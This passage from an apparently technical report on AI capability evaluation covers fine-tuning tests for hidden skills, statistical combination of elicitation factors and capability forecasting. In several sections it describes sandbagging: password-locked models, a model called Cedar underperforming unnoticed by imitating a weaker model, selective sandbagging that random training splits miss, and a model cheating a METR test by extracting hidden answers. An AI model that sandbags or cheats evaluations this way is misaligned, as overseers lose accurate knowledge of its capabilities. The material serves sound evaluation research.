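Subtracting the final error from the error on each question and adding up the differences gives 10 × 1.5 + 90 × 0.1 = 24 bits for model A and 100 × 1.5 + 400 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.3 = 700 bits for model B. The two models' scores match each other both before and after training, but model A probably had most of the skill already, while model B probably had to learn much of it.

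How quickly performance improves during fine-tuning can also help show whether the model is learning a skill or already had it. A new skill with many separate parts tends to improve slowly until the training data have covered most of them. If there are 100 equally common parts and each example covers one, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all. If the model already has the skill, one example may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and kinds of task, elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

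A quick gain from fine-tuning is better evidence than a slow one that the model already had the skill. However, the password-locked models needed a few hundred examples on MMLU even though they already had the knowledge. Each answer to a four-option question carries up to 2 bits when the options are equally likely, so 300 answers can carry up to 600 bits. An evaluator who looked only at the amount of training data could have mistaken a withheld skill for a newly taught one.

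Quick gains can also mislead. Some early improvement may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the error only on the answer. A single demonstration can also contain the whole solution, as happened with tic-tac-toe. And because the measure averages over all test questions, it can miss a rare skill. If training removes 1 bit of error on 1% of the questions, the average improves by only 0.01 bits.

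The type of training alone doesn't show whether it revealed a capability or created one. Li and Liu argue that reinforcement learning can help create a capability, but only when the reward is combined with search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can reach. An evaluator who gives a model new tools and weeks of practice may well have taught it a new capability.

No single number of bits separates a hidden skill from a newly learned one in general, so an evaluator should calibrate the test. One way is to run the same training on a model with a planted hidden skill and on a model known to lack the skill. If the suspect model absorbs about as much information as the first model and far less than the second, it probably already had the skill. Training on random answers gives another check, since the result should be close to zero bits.

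### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

To estimate what a model might do on its own initiative in deployment, an evaluator wants a score after fine-tuning that the model is unlikely to exceed later. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, the Redwood post, argues that this requires three things to be true:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
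2. Underperforming on the training tasks brings a lower reward or a higher error.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the removal carries over to the test tasks.

A model that underperforms on only some tasks may never do so during training. Redwood gives the hypothetical example of a model that sandbags only when asked to collude with another model. If ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing, the collusion task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test set, and training will not have corrected the model's behavior on it. A larger training sample helps only if the model sandbags on enough tasks. If it sandbags on 2% of tasks, a random set of 30 training tasks has a 55% chance of including none of them. Oak's results support this concern, since training on other tasks barely improved its hacking score.

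Selective sandbagging is also risky for the model. A model that fails a few tasks while doing well on similar ones looks suspicious, and one that underperforms broadly gives training more chances to correct it. But these risks help evaluators only when they know how well the model should perform. Cedar underperformed on many tests without arousing suspicion because it imitated a real weaker model.

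The training signal may also fail to penalise underperformance. If human demonstrations are worse than what the model could do, the model can match them perfectly while still withholding effort. Models may have better strategies than people would think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to work like a person could lower their performance.

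Redwood replies that people can put much more effort into a demonstration than the model puts into the task, for example by spending a week on something an agent does in five minutes. This should work until models are far better than people at the task. The evaluator can also use reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, if someone can reliably judge the results.

Reinforcement learning can also fail if a model avoids promising strategies so consistently that training never finds a success to reward. One method used by Greenblatt and colleagues generated 32,000 answers over the whole training run. If a model gave a correct answer once in a million attempts, there would be a 97% chance that none of those answers was correct. Redwood suggests having people propose strategies and check that the model carries them out competently. That should work for strategies people can think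 of and recognise, but not for ones they have never considered.

Another objection is that good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Redwood replies that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. The single-demonstration results support this reply for artificially locked models. The reply is less convincing if the model rarely underperforms, because the underperformance then hardly affects the training error. It is also less convincing if the model's ability depends on learning over weeks of work that no training run reproduces.

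Researchers can test this argument by planting a hidden capability in a copy of the model and checking that their fine-tuning recovers it. If it doesn't, a low score from the original after the same training is poor evidence of low capability. Recovering the capability makes the evidence better, but the test covers only capabilities that the researchers could already bring out, because they need to know how the model scores when it isn't hiding the capability to tell whether training recovered it.

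## Combining the factors into one estimate with an interval

After the earlier steps, an evaluator may have a score from a test with help, a factor for that help, and a factor for the stronger elicitation that the specified actor could use. All three are uncertain, so the evaluator needs a statistical model to combine their values and errors.

Suppose a new model solves 12 of 50 hacking tasks when each task comes with hints. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would succeed without hints, both in the current scaffold and in a better one that an attacker might build.

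### The terms of the model

For one model attempting one task,

log-odds of success = model ability − task difficulty + amplifier effect + model-by-amplifier interaction

The amplifier effect is the average logarithm of the amplification factor across models. The interaction is how much a particular model's log factor differs from that average. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, a task has a difficulty of 4, hints add 2.3 to the log-odds of success on average, and this model gains 0.5 less than average. Without hints, its log-odds are 1 − 4 = −3, a success rate of about 5%. With hints, they are −3 + 2.3 − 0.5 = −1.2, or about 23%. The hints multiply this model's odds by about 6, compared with about 10 for the average model.

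The first two terms alone make up the Rasch model, which psychologists have used since 1960 to analyse exams. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so evaluators usually fix the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero. The Rasch model gives each AI model a single ability, so it predicts that a stronger AI model will do better on every task and can't account for some AI models suiting some tasks better than others. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension with a term for this. An evaluator who cares about one kind of task can avoid much of the problem by testing only on that kind.

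Different experiments identify different terms:

| Experiment | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Several models on the same tasks, unaided | Differences in ability between models and in difficulty between tasks |
| One model with and without the amplifier | That model's own factor, which combines the amplifier effect and the interaction |
| Several models, each with and without the amplifier | The average effect, and how much the factor varies between models |
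| Repeated runs of the same model on the same task | Variation from run to run |
| A new model with the amplifier only | The sum of its ability and its log factor, but neither separately |

The evaluator in the example has run only the last experiment on the new model, so the factor must be estimated from other models. The most informative source is a fully crossed design, in which every model attempts every task under every condition. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses such a design for models and scaffolds. Public leaderboards are usually missing some combinations. If some models have run only in one scaffold and the rest only in another, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that a Bayesian model will still produce an estimate, but the estimate will come from its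 starting assumptions.

Researchers disagree about whether the interaction is needed. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, left it out and added a scaffold's ability to a model's. They then predicted results for held-out pairs of models and scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 93% of the time, compared with 95% for a statistical model fitted to all the data and 85% for a baseline that used only task difficulty.

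This is good evidence that adding abilities helps predict which tasks an agent will solve, but weak evidence that the interaction is small. The score depends mostly on knowing which tasks are hard. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger of the two, a very different assumption, a similar score fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. Starace tested whether the effects of three scaffolds were the same across five models and clearly rejected this, no matter how he treated attempts that had failed for technical reasons. Ge and colleagues also caution that the additive assumption may stop holding as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. For a capability estimate, it seems safer to include the interaction and estimate its size from the data.

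### Borrowing a factor from earlier models

Suppose the evaluator has tested five earlier models with and without the hints and found factors of 4, 6, 10, 17 and 25. The geometric mean of these factors is 10, and each log factor has a standard error of 0.37.

If the evaluator assumes that the hints have the same factor for every model, the five results put that factor between about 8 and 13. This interval is far too narrow, because the measured factors differ by more than their errors can explain. At the other extreme, if the evaluator treats each model as unrelated to the others, the five results provide no information about the new one.

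Partial pooling lies between these extremes. It assumes that each model has its own factor and that the log factors come from a common normal distribution, whose mean and spread the evaluator estimates. The five log factors have a variance of 0.56. Measurement error accounts for 0.14 of this (0.37²), which leaves 0.42 for real differences between models. The mean of five models has its own variance of 0.56/5, or 0.11. For a new model,

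variance of the log factor = 0.42 + 0.11 = 0.53

With a standard deviation of 0.73, the median factor is 10 and the 90% interval is 3 to 33. Partial pooling also moves extreme estimates for the earlier models towards the average. The factor of 25 becomes about 20, because part of its distance from the average is probably luck.

Statisticians have long used this approach to combine medical studies from several centres, as *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) notes. Several groups now recommend related methods for AI. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, argues for regression models that estimate each test item's difficulty and divide the variance among its sources. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer AISI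 software for partial pooling, which they say gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

An evaluator can check whether pooling helps by leaving out some of the data and predicting it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial, used this kind of check to compare a statistical model with separate effects for each task to one that pooled them. The researchers then chose a pooled version to estimate the ratio of success rates with and without language models.

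However, five models give only a rough estimate of the spread. An interval that allowed for this would run from about 2 to 47. The calculation also assumes that the new model is like the earlier ones. If the factor has been falling with each generation, the evaluator should fit the trend instead of using the average. The rest of the example keeps the interval of 3 to 33, which slightly understates the evaluator's uncertainty.

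### Discounting the hints

The score with hints is 24%, so the log-odds are log(12/38) = −1.15. Their standard error is the square root of 1/successes + 1/failures:

√(1/12 + 1/38) = 0.33

Removing the hints means subtracting log(10), which is 2.30, with its standard deviation of 0.73. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, their variances add:

unaided log-odds = −1.15 − 2.30 = −3.46 (before rounding)

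standard deviation = √(0.33² + 0.73²) = 0.80

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from −4.77 to −2.14. Converting back to success rates gives a median of about 3%, with an interval of 0.8% to 10.5%.

The variances are 0.11 for the score and 0.53 for the factor, so the factor accounts for about 83% of the total. Running more tasks with hints would therefore help very little. If the evaluator ran 500 tasks and 120 succeeded, the interval would narrow only to 0.9–9.6%.

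This calculation uses average success rates, so the factor of 10 must apply to the odds of the average success rate on similar tasks. As with scaffolds, the factor for each individual task, which the formula at the start uses, is usually larger. If task difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, dividing the odds on each task by 10 lowers the average success rate from 24% to about 6%, rather than the 3% that results from dividing the odds of the average by 10. An evaluator who has per-task factors should apply them to each task and then average the results.

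### Separating runs from tasks

The 500 tasks have to be 500 different tasks. If the evaluator runs the same 50 tasks ten times each, the results are less informative about hacking tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variation. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average score = (V + W/N) / M

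where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W is the average of p(1−p), the variance of a single run on a task with success rate p. More runs reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both.

They illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. If the evaluator cared only about those 20 tasks, the calculation would not include V, and enough runs could make the standard error arbitrarily small. In a safety evaluation, the tasks usually stand for a wider class, so the calculation should include V.

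With one run per task, V and W add up to the ordinary variance p(1−p), where p is the average success rate, so the standard error of 0.33 in the example already includes both. Suppose the evaluator instead ran each of the 50 tasks ten times and got 120 successes, and half of the single-run variance came from differences between tasks. The score's standard error would then be 4.5 points, compared with 1.9 for 500 separate tasks. The interval for unaided success would be 0.9% to 10.1%. Treating the runs as 500 separate tasks would hardly change this interval because the factor is so uncertain, but it would change it a great deal if the evaluator knew the factor well.

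### Projecting up to a better scaffold

Suppose past improvements in scaffolds suggest that the attacker's scaffold would multiply the unaided odds by 2, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.3. The log of that factor is 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The evaluator adds 0.69 to the unaided log-odds and adds the square of 0.31 to the total variance.

| Step | Log-odds | Standard deviation | Success rate (90% interval) |
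|---|---|---|---|
| Score with hints | −1.15 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Remove the hints | −2.30 | 0.73 | |
| Unaided | −3.46 | 0.80 | 3% (0.8% to 10.5%) |
| Add the better scaffold | +0.69 | 0.31 | |
| Unaided in the better scaffold | −2.76 | 0.86 | 6% (1.5% to just over 20%) |

A success rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20, which is 0.66 standard deviations above the estimate. The chance that the success rate exceeds 10% is therefore about 25%. Reporting only "about 6%" would hide that chance, which matters if the evaluator has set a safety threshold at 10%.

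### If the unaided runs fail

The evaluator now runs 50 similar tasks without hints, and the model fails them all. A model with a success rate of 1% would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, while a model with a rate of 10% would do so only 0.5% of the time. Weighting each possible success rate by the chance of 50 failures lowers the median estimate of the unaided success rate from 3% to 1.7%, with an interval of 0.6% to 4.4%. The central estimate of the hint factor rises from 10 to about 17. The chance that the model would succeed on more than 10% of tasks in the better scaffold falls from about 25% to about 4%. If the model had solved 5 of the 50 tasks, all these estimates would have moved in the opposite direction.

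The failures have to reflect limits in the model's capability, though. If a tool was broken or the model withheld effort, the same calculation would make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that was too low.

### Four mistakes that make the estimate wrong

Multiplying factors that overlap counts the same gain twice. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time by default. A better prompt alone triples its odds of success, giving 25%, and a better scaffold alone doubles them, giving 18%. If both help mainly by making the model plan, the two together might multiply the odds by 4 instead of 6, giving 31% instead of 40%. An evaluator can measure the overlap by testing all four combinations of prompt and scaffold. Amplifiers can also reinforce each other, as when a large token budget is useful only in a scaffold that summarises old material. In the running example, the scaffold's factor has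 to come from runs without hints. If the hints already provide some of the same help as the scaffold, a factor from runs with hints would be too small.

Treating correlated errors as independent can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Models that gain a lot from hints may also gain a lot from scaffolds, perhaps because they plan badly without help. The example subtracts one log factor and adds the other, so errors that rise and fall together partly cancel. A correlation of 0.6 between the two log factors narrows the final interval from 1.5%–21% to about 2%–16%, while a correlation of −0.6 widens it to about 1.2%–25%. When an evaluator adds both log factors, as when projecting the combined effect of a scaffold and a larger budget, a positive correlation widens the interval instead.

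Correlation is most extreme when the evaluator uses the same data twice. If the evaluator estimates the hint factor by comparing the 50 runs with hints to 50 unaided runs, and then divides the score with hints by that factor, the runs with hints cancel out. This leaves the unaided score, with only the error of the unaided runs.

A third mistake is to use one factor across the whole range of success rates, including near 0% and 100%. Suppose faulty scoring makes 5% of the tasks impossible to pass, and an amplifier multiplies the odds of success on the rest by 10. A model that solves 80% of the working tasks would then solve 98% of them, but its overall score would rise from 76% to 93%, an apparent odds factor of only 4. For a model that solves 2% of the working tasks, the apparent factor would be 9.9. A similar limit affected some of Starace's comparisons, where two models in the basic scaffold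 had already solved all the harder tasks with attached documents, so planning could not improve their scores.

When success rates are near 0%, the measured factor depends on arbitrary choices. If a model solves 12 of 50 tasks with hints and none of 50 without, the factor is infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each condition, which gives a factor of 33, but adding a tenth of each gives 159. Fitting the counts directly, as partial pooling can, is better because it treats 0 out of 50 as weak evidence of a low rate. Evaluators should also measure the factor on tasks with success rates similar to those in the estimate.

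Finally, pooling cooperative models with one that may be sandbagging distorts the estimates for both. Suppose a sixth earlier model deliberately scored the same with and without hints, so its measured factor was 1. Including it would lower the average factor from 10 to about 7. The evaluator would then adjust too little for the new model's hints and estimate unaided success at 4.4% instead of 3%. When projecting up, the same mistake would make the estimate too low.

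The more serious problem arises when the new model itself sandbags, because partial pooling assumes that it responds to hints as the cooperative models did. Luettgau and colleagues point out that an evaluator can include sandbagging as a separate term. That works for experiments in which researchers made some models sandbag, but the evaluator usually doesn't know whether a new model is sandbagging. The evaluator should first try to remove any sandbagging by fine-tuning. If doubt remains, they should give one estimate assuming the model is trying and another assuming it is not.

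### Choosing the next experiment

More evidence about the hint factor could reduce the final variance of 0.74 the most, because that factor contributes 72% of it. The score with hints contributes 15% and the scaffold factor 13%. Each share is the most that an experiment on that quantity could remove, so the evaluator still has to compare how much variance feasible experiments would remove.

| Next experiment | Interval in the better scaffold |
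|---|---|
| None | 1.5% to 21% |
| 450 more tasks with hints, at the same 24% rate | 1.7% to 19% |
| 200 new tasks without hints, of which 6 succeed | 2.7% to 12% |

The unaided runs help more because they measure unaided success directly, which reduces the error from both the hints and the score. After those runs, the scaffold factor accounts for about 40% of the remaining variance, so it makes sense to build a trial version of the scaffold and measure its effect.

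If unaided success is too rare to observe, the evaluator can measure the hint factor on easier tasks of the same kind. Testing the hints on additional earlier models can reduce the 0.11 that comes from having tested just five, but only evidence about the new model can reduce the 0.42 that comes from real differences between models.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how well a test ranks models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the leaderboard it studies, it estimates that even infinitely many similar tasks would improve this by less than 0.1, because each model has run in only a few scaffolds. Its formula for one benchmark is

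reliability = A / (A + B/t + C/s + D/(ts))

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. A is the variance in ability between models, B is the variance in how well models suit particular tasks, C is the variance of the model-by-scaffold interaction, and D is everything else, including run-to-run noise.

Suppose A and B are 1, C is 0.5 and D is 3.3. Running each model on 50 tasks in two scaffolds gives a reliability of 0.77, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.80. Running 25 tasks in four scaffolds also takes 100 runs per model but gives 0.83. This formula is for rankings, so it leaves out any effect a scaffold has on all models equally. An evaluator estimating a success rate has to include that effect, so testing several scaffolds matters even more.

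### When no distribution for the factor is defensible

The interval of 3 to 33 depended on having five comparable models. Sometimes there are none, because the amplifier is new, no one has measured it on similar tasks, or the model may be sandbagging. It would then be more honest to report a bound or a set of scenarios, because an interval would look precise but come mostly from a guessed distribution.

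Assuming only that hints can't make the model worse, its unaided success rate is no higher than its rate with hints. If the model solves 12 of 50 tasks with hints, the 95% upper bound on its unaided rate is about 35%. This bound is much less informative than the earlier estimate, but it doesn't depend on the size of the factor. The evaluator should still check a few transcripts, because a misleading hint can lower a score.

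If experts can defend limits for the hint factor but can't say how likely the values between them are, the evaluator can calculate the unaided rate at each limit. With a factor between 3 and 33, the rate would be between 0.9% and 9.5%. Allowing for error in the score widens this range to between 0.6% and 15%. It is wider than the earlier 90% interval because that interval treats an extreme factor and a large error in the score as unlikely to occur together.

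When there are two or more unknown factors, a table of scenarios shows which combinations matter. These are the central estimates for the new model in the better scaffold:

| | Scaffold factor 1.2 | Scaffold factor 2 | Scaffold factor 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint factor 3 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| Hint factor 10 | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Hint factor 33 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

With a scaffold factor of 2, the estimate exceeds 10% only if the hint factor is below about 5.7. People can then argue about whether the hint factor is below that threshold, and the evaluator knows which experiment could settle the question. The nine cells are not equally likely, so readers shouldn't average them or count how many exceed 10%. An evaluator who assigns probabilities to the cells has a distribution and should explain where it came from.

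## Carrying the uncertainty into capability forecasts

An estimate with an interval describes one model on one date. Developers and governments also want to know when models will reach a dangerous level, such as completing hacking tasks that take an expert a week. Such a forecast extends a trend in measured scores, and an unknown amplification factor can change both the height and the slope of that trend.

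### Level and slope

Suppose measured time horizons double every four months, and better elicitation would multiply every model's horizon by the same unknown factor F. The elicited trend then runs parallel to the measured one and reaches any threshold sooner:

months sooner = doubling time × log₂(F)

A factor of 1.2 is about a quarter of a doubling, which brings the threshold date forward by about 1 month. A factor of 4 is two doublings, which brings it forward by 8 months. If an evaluator knows only that F is between 1.2 and 4, the date is therefore uncertain by about 7 months, however distant the threshold is.

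If the factor changes from one model to the next, the error grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months for two years, a 64-fold increase, while the elicitation gap shrinks from fourfold to none. The measured horizon starts at a quarter of the true one and ends equal to it, so it rises 256-fold, doubling every three months. If the true horizon keeps growing at the same rate, extending the measured trend for another two years will give a forecast four times too long, because the gap has already closed and can't add more growth. If the gap had instead widened from none to fourfold over the first two years, the measured horizon would have doubled only every six months.

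The measured series alone can't show which of these happened, so the evaluator has to test old and new models with both weak and strong elicitation. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus 2, a scaffold with only a command line. Codex's advantage was 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 points for GPT-5.4, so progress between the two models looks about 21 points larger in Terminus 2. The gap was larger for the smaller GPT-5.4 models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38% in Terminus 2 and 51% in Codex, and the even smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 37% and 52%.

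A change to the test can also look like progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models and left the older results out of its default graph, which is the right way to avoid a false jump in the trend.

### Separate forecasts for low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) dealt with the elicitation gap by making two forecasts. Both start from a model's release date and use its Elo rating as an intermediate step. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, then a curve from rating to benchmark score:

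Elo = c × release date + d

log-odds of success = e × Elo + f

The intermediate step lets the forecasters use more data, because nearly all leading models have a public rating, but developers often keep training compute secret. The forecasters tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests involved predictions only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

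For low elicitation, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold that had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, so its odds of success were 3.3 times as high in the public scaffold.

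The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. That is a factor of 5.7 in odds, so the gap was forecast to grow. Part of that growth may reflect improvements in public scaffolds, since the high-elicitation data almost always used a different scaffold for each model. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and January 2028 with low elicitation.

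On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two forecasts for January 2026 were close, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is small because people had put far less effort into elicitation on that benchmark. A small gap in public data can therefore mean that few people have looked for a better scaffold.

### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench's organisers use to compare models, is the closest match to the low-elicitation condition. Wizwand's results page *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with this scaffold in February 2026. For high elicitation, There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists developer-reported scores of 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

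| | Forecast for January 2026 | Result around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 78% |
| High elicitation | 87% | 81% |
| Gap | 33 points | 3 points |

The forecast for high elicitation was fairly good. It may have been better than the table suggests, because Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), another collection of results, gives 85% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecast for the simple scaffold was far too low, mainly because the gap almost disappeared. These sites copy their figures from elsewhere, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but small errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

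The dates for reaching 90% show the same pattern. In April 2026, Inside Job listed Claude Mythos Preview, which wasn't generally available, at 93.9%, while the best score on There's An AI For That was 87.6%. The high-elicitation forecast, which gave March as the date, was therefore about right if restricted models count. The low-elicitation forecast was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent.

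Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for models trained to reason for longer. Such training, along with practice at agent work, probably closed much of the gap. A larger token budget is a less likely explanation, since Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per task, below the researchers' limit of 2 million.

The benchmark itself turned out to be faulty. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%. The high-elicitation forecast may therefore have missed partly because of bad tests. Leading models had also seen some of the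 benchmark's problems in training. Scores of 94% to 97% are hard to interpret because the models may have remembered the particular solutions that the tests accept.

A forecaster can allow for faulty tasks by letting the curve level off below 100%. Pimpale and colleagues did not do this for SWE-bench Verified. Switching to the newer SWE-Bench Pro doesn't remove the problem, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

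### Amplified scores as an early signal

Extending a trend requires scores above zero. When every current model fails a task, an amplifier can sometimes show which models are getting closer to success.

One approach is to take enough samples to see very rare successes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers until r of them were correct and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. With up to 100,000 samples per problem, they could measure success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that success on several tasks followed

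success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. They then predicted the scores of models with 2.4 billion parameters.

Their best-known prediction was a score of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the actual score was 5.990%. Their other three predictions, made with the same method, missed by 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. All four were short extrapolations, since the 2.4-billion-parameter models took only about 2.6 times as much compute to train as the largest models used for the fit.

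The researchers stopped sampling after r successes, with r set to 1 or 2. Stopping at the first success and estimating the rate as 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, overestimates small success rates on average. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimates average about 7 in 1,000. An evaluator can remove this bias by waiting for two successes and using 1/(K − 1).

The formula also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models have to learn an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples, which left gaps in the data.

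Another approach is to fine-tune weak models on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe a model's strength by its loss L, which is its error in predicting text and falls as the model improves. The score stays at a floor B until the loss drops below an emergence point E, and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Fine-tuning lets weaker models succeed, so it moves E to a higher loss. The researchers found that with D training examples, the emergence point is roughly

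E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted these constants to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training and fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when models will succeed without fine-tuning. In effect, this uses a fitted curve instead of a single factor to discount the help from fine-tuning.

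On four benchmarks, the forecasts were close to the points at which the skills later emerged in larger models. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which the skill emerged. On the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained on about half. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for large training runs doubles about every 9 months. At that rate, the method would give 18 months of warning on the first two benchmarks and 9 months on the others, or less if training methods also improve.

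Snell and colleagues also studied a harder programming benchmark, on which the best Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no Llama 2 model was that large.

A larger test used hints. In 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed small models part of a worked solution and varied how much of it they revealed. Apart from limits at the top and bottom, their formula is

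log-odds of success = β₁ × scale + β₂ × hint level + β₃

where scale is the logarithm of training compute or model size. They fitted it to small models at eleven hint levels, then set the hint level to zero and the scale to that of a larger model. The term β₂ × hint level is the logarithm of an amplification factor, and the formula assumes that this factor is the same for every model in a family.

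The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted only to scores without hints. In one version of the method, a stronger model influenced each word that the small models wrote. The researchers used this version to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as any model in the fit. Their prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%.

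These results are encouraging, but they come from mathematics and question-answering tests with known solutions. The main results also leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints. The researchers used two kinds of partial solution as hints. Forecasts far beyond the data were much too low with one kind and much too high with the other, so averaging the forecasts worked partly because the errors cancelled.

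Chance in training also limits these forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run per model size instead of three, the average error of the version with a stronger model rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of several model sizes, where runs of the same size differ only in their random starting values. The same skill appeared at different times in different runs and never appeared in some small models. A forecast for a single future model should therefore be less certain than a forecast for the average.

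There is less evidence for agents. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes tests that use records of successful agent runs to judge models before developers train them for agent work. Across ten models, the tests' rankings closely matched how the finished versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. This could help a developer choose which model to train further, but a ranking doesn't predict what score a model will reach or when.

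### Elicitation experiments as forecasts

AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could be a way to forecast capabilities with few resources, because a strongly elicited score may indicate future default scores. This is plausible, since developers often build gains from elicitation into later models. In the SWE-bench example, a later model scored 78% in a simple scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62% in the best scaffold was closer to that score than the low-elicitation forecast of 54%. But this is a single case picked in hindsight.

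The suggestion could fail in two ways. Some gains, such as those from making 10,000 attempts with an answer key, may never become part of a model's default performance. Later models may also have skills that no elicitation of current models reveals.

To test the idea, evaluators would have to record forecasts before the results exist. For each of many models and sets of tasks, they would measure the elicited score and predict when a newer model will match it under default conditions. If elicitation doubles the time horizon and horizons double every four months, for example, the prediction would be about four months. Once the newer models are out, the evaluators can check whether using elicited scores produced smaller errors than extending the default trend. The tasks should stay private so that newer models can't match the score by having seen the answers. Reporting each amplifier separately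 would also help, because scaffolds may predict future default scores better than retries do.

### When the scoring rule matters more than sampling error

A forecast also depends on how evaluators score the latest model. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon that differ only in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
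|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

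If horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. The whole sampling interval under the standard rule spans 12 months, and METR's interval for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 to 350 minutes, spans about 9 months. Excluding the cheating runs from the Sol estimate doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

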